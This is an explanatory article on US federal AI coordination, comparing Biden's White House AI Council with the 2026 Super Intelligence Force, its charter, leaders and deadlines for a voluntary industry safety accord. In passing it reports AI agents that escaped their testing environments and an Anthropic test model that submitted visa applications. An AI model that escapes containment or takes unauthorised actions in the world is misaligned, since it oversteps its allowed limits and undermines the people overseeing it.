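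Defenders of the order replied that most of its requirements fell on federal agencies. The main requirement for AI developers was to report on their most powerful models, and Biden had set the reporting threshold above the computing power used for any model known at the time. Some Republicans objected on principle to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to require these reports. They also worried that guidance written for agencies would later become rules for everyone else.

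Ben Buchanan, who had become Biden's special adviser on AI, argued on Ezra Klein's podcast in March 2025 that safety measures can speed up the adoption of a technology. He gave the example of nineteenth-century railroads, which people used more willingly once air brakes and better signals made them less deadly. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that safety rules always slow an industry, but it doesn't show that these particular rules would have helped.

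Neither side said much about the Council. A president who wants fewer rules still has to keep departments from working against each other, so the objections to Biden's policies didn't really apply to having a coordinator.

### Three advisers and an action plan

On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave three White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan to achieve this. They were the assistant to the president for science and technology, Michael Kratsios; the special adviser for AI and crypto, David Sacks; and the national security adviser, who was Mike Waltz until May 2025 and then Marco Rubio. They had to coordinate with the economic and domestic policy advisers and the director of OMB. Other agency heads took part only if considered relevant, whereas Biden had given 14 departments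 permanent seats on the AI Council.

The same three advisers had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. If they found something that conflicted with the new policy, the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it, as far as the law allowed. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

Three aides who worked directly for the president took over setting AI policy. They could agree on a text faster than 29 people could, but departments had no standing forum in which to object if, for example, a plan for exporting chips conflicted with their work.

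The White House published the plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions for agencies. It did not propose a new cabinet council to oversee them.

### The council that survived

The Chief AI Officer Council continued after the order that created it was revoked. The revocation ended the council's legal basis in Section 10.1, as it also ended that of the White House AI Council, but OMB chaired the Chief AI Officer Council and could convene agency officials on its own authority. In April 2025 OMB replaced Biden's guidance on agencies' use of AI with a new memorandum, under which agencies kept their Chief AI Officers and OMB continued to convene them as a council.

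The July action plan went further and recommended making this council the "primary venue for interagency coordination and collaboration on AI adoption". The council was also supposed to work with the government's existing councils for areas such as data, privacy and information technology. Trump probably kept this council because his administration, like Biden's, wanted agencies to use more AI.

It did not replace the White House AI Council, however, because "adoption" here means agencies' own use of AI.

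In September 2025, GAO counted ten oversight and advisory groups with a role in federal AI, three more than in its report on Biden's order. None was a cabinet-level successor with the Council's broad remit. The National Science and Technology Council still had cabinet secretaries as members, but it covered science and technology in general. The White House task force on AI education, which Trump created in April 2025, also included several secretaries, but it dealt only with schools and training.

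### The Super Intelligence Force

More than a year later, Trump created a new general coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force, which he announced on October 4, 2026, would coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and had ordered agencies to adopt it the week before.

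Trump named four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs the Force.
- Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC.
- Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering.
- Scott Kupor, the director of OPM.

The leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The choice of leaders is very different from Biden's. Under Biden's order, the Director of National Intelligence led no tasks, the FTC could join the Council only by invitation, and OPM had no seat.

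The rest of the membership is less clear. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross helps run one of its working groups, and Kratsios has attended a meeting, but this doesn't prove that either is a member.

The Force's legal basis is also uncertain. News reports trace it to a post on Truth Social, Trump's social media platform, not to an executive order. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no statutory authority, budget or "place in government" when Trump named its leaders. A president can ask officials to meet and advise him without a formal order, so this doesn't make the Force unlawful. But it probably has to rely on the powers its members already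 hold in their own jobs.

Those powers are considerable. Stan noted that Ferguson was already leading an FTC investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. This gives companies a reason to take the Force seriously, but it could also make them more reluctant to tell the Force about accidents, since one of its leaders might use the information against them.

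Trump gave few details of what the Force would do, beyond meeting AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, and public-interest and religious groups. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the Force would review current law and consider what Congress might do, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). He expected oversight to develop through discussion, and compared this to the way financial firms had worked out risk models with their regulators. He argued that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would leave the country more exposed to its adversaries.

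The Force also faced disagreements inside the administration. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models, while Michael was wary of rules that might slow development or reduce competition. Kupor told Curi that AI regulation might be divided among several agencies. He opposed setting rules too early on the basis of "a static set of knowledge".

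### The charter and the first meeting

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026, and adopted its charter. This started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Counting from that date, the window closes on February 12, 2027. By then the Force has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (AFP, 2026), which cited the Wall Street Journal.

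At the meeting, the Force agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Gold listed three subjects for the report: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and the control of AI models and accountability for them. The first two overlap with work Biden assigned to Homeland Security, Energy and other departments in 2023.

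The leaders also divided up the work. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton and Cairncross took charge of a working group on a safety accord between Trump and AI companies, while Michael was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and similar problems. The first case before the Force involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

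Despite the warning, members did not discuss any new laws or regulations at the meeting, Stan reported, citing Bloomberg. A company that told the Force about an incident late would therefore not have broken any of the Force's own rules, although the FTC or another regulator might still have grounds to act.

### The deadlines for AI companies

By early December, the Force's most concrete work was on the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed it in September as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

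On December 3, members of the Force met the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and agreed on dates. Each company had until December 31, 2026 to set up a model safety team and engage an outside auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each also had to announce by that day how it would introduce controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls were due by January 31, 2027. The companies also said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

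These dates, which the September accord lacked, make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word. But the pledges are still voluntary, and auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, long before anyone learned whether its models were safe.

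Kupor and other officials think securities law gives audits and reports to corporate boards more force than this suggests, Curi reported. For example, investors might sue a company that hid a bad audit from them. How well that works will depend on what auditors examine and how much of it companies disclose.

### How the Force compares with the Council

| | White House AI Council | Super Intelligence Force |
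|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 12 of Executive Order 14110 | Announcement by the president, then a charter; no statute |
| Chair | Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy | Director of National Intelligence |
| Membership | Chair and 28 named posts, including most of the cabinet | Four named leaders, plus Vance and Bessent; full list unclear |
| Task | Coordinate agencies' AI policies and their engagement with industry | Coordinate federal AI policy, consult companies and the public, and report on risks and opportunities |
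| Duration | No end date; lasted just under 15 months | 120 days from October 15, 2026 |
| Reporting line | None specified | The president and his chief of staff |

Biden's design for the Council suited an order that gave work to nearly every department. The Secretary of Labor could learn what Commerce was planning before it affected employers, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services could object to a safety policy that ignored hospitals. Because the Council had no end date, it could also track tasks that agencies had to repeat every year. The order set out the Council's membership and mandate, so outsiders at least knew who was supposed to take part.

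The main arguments for Trump's design are its speed and its direct contact with companies. The Force agreed on dates with six companies seven weeks after its first meeting. A short deadline also makes it harder for members to put off a difficult recommendation. The Force's leaders run their own agencies, so they can act on some decisions themselves. Reed had to rely on others to carry out what the Council discussed, though he was better placed to be a neutral chair.

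Congress also has more power over Clayton than it had over Reed, because the Senate must confirm a Director of National Intelligence and its intelligence committee can question him in hearings. But the four leaders have other full-time jobs, and departments that deal with workers, patients or schools have no named seat among them. Kupor planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries first, so those departments may be heard only if they are invited.

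The Force's 120-day term could be too short for the accord. The companies' board committees are supposed to meet by January 31, less than two weeks before the term ends, and the auditors may still be working after that. If Trump does not extend the Force, he will have to assign another body or official to check the results.
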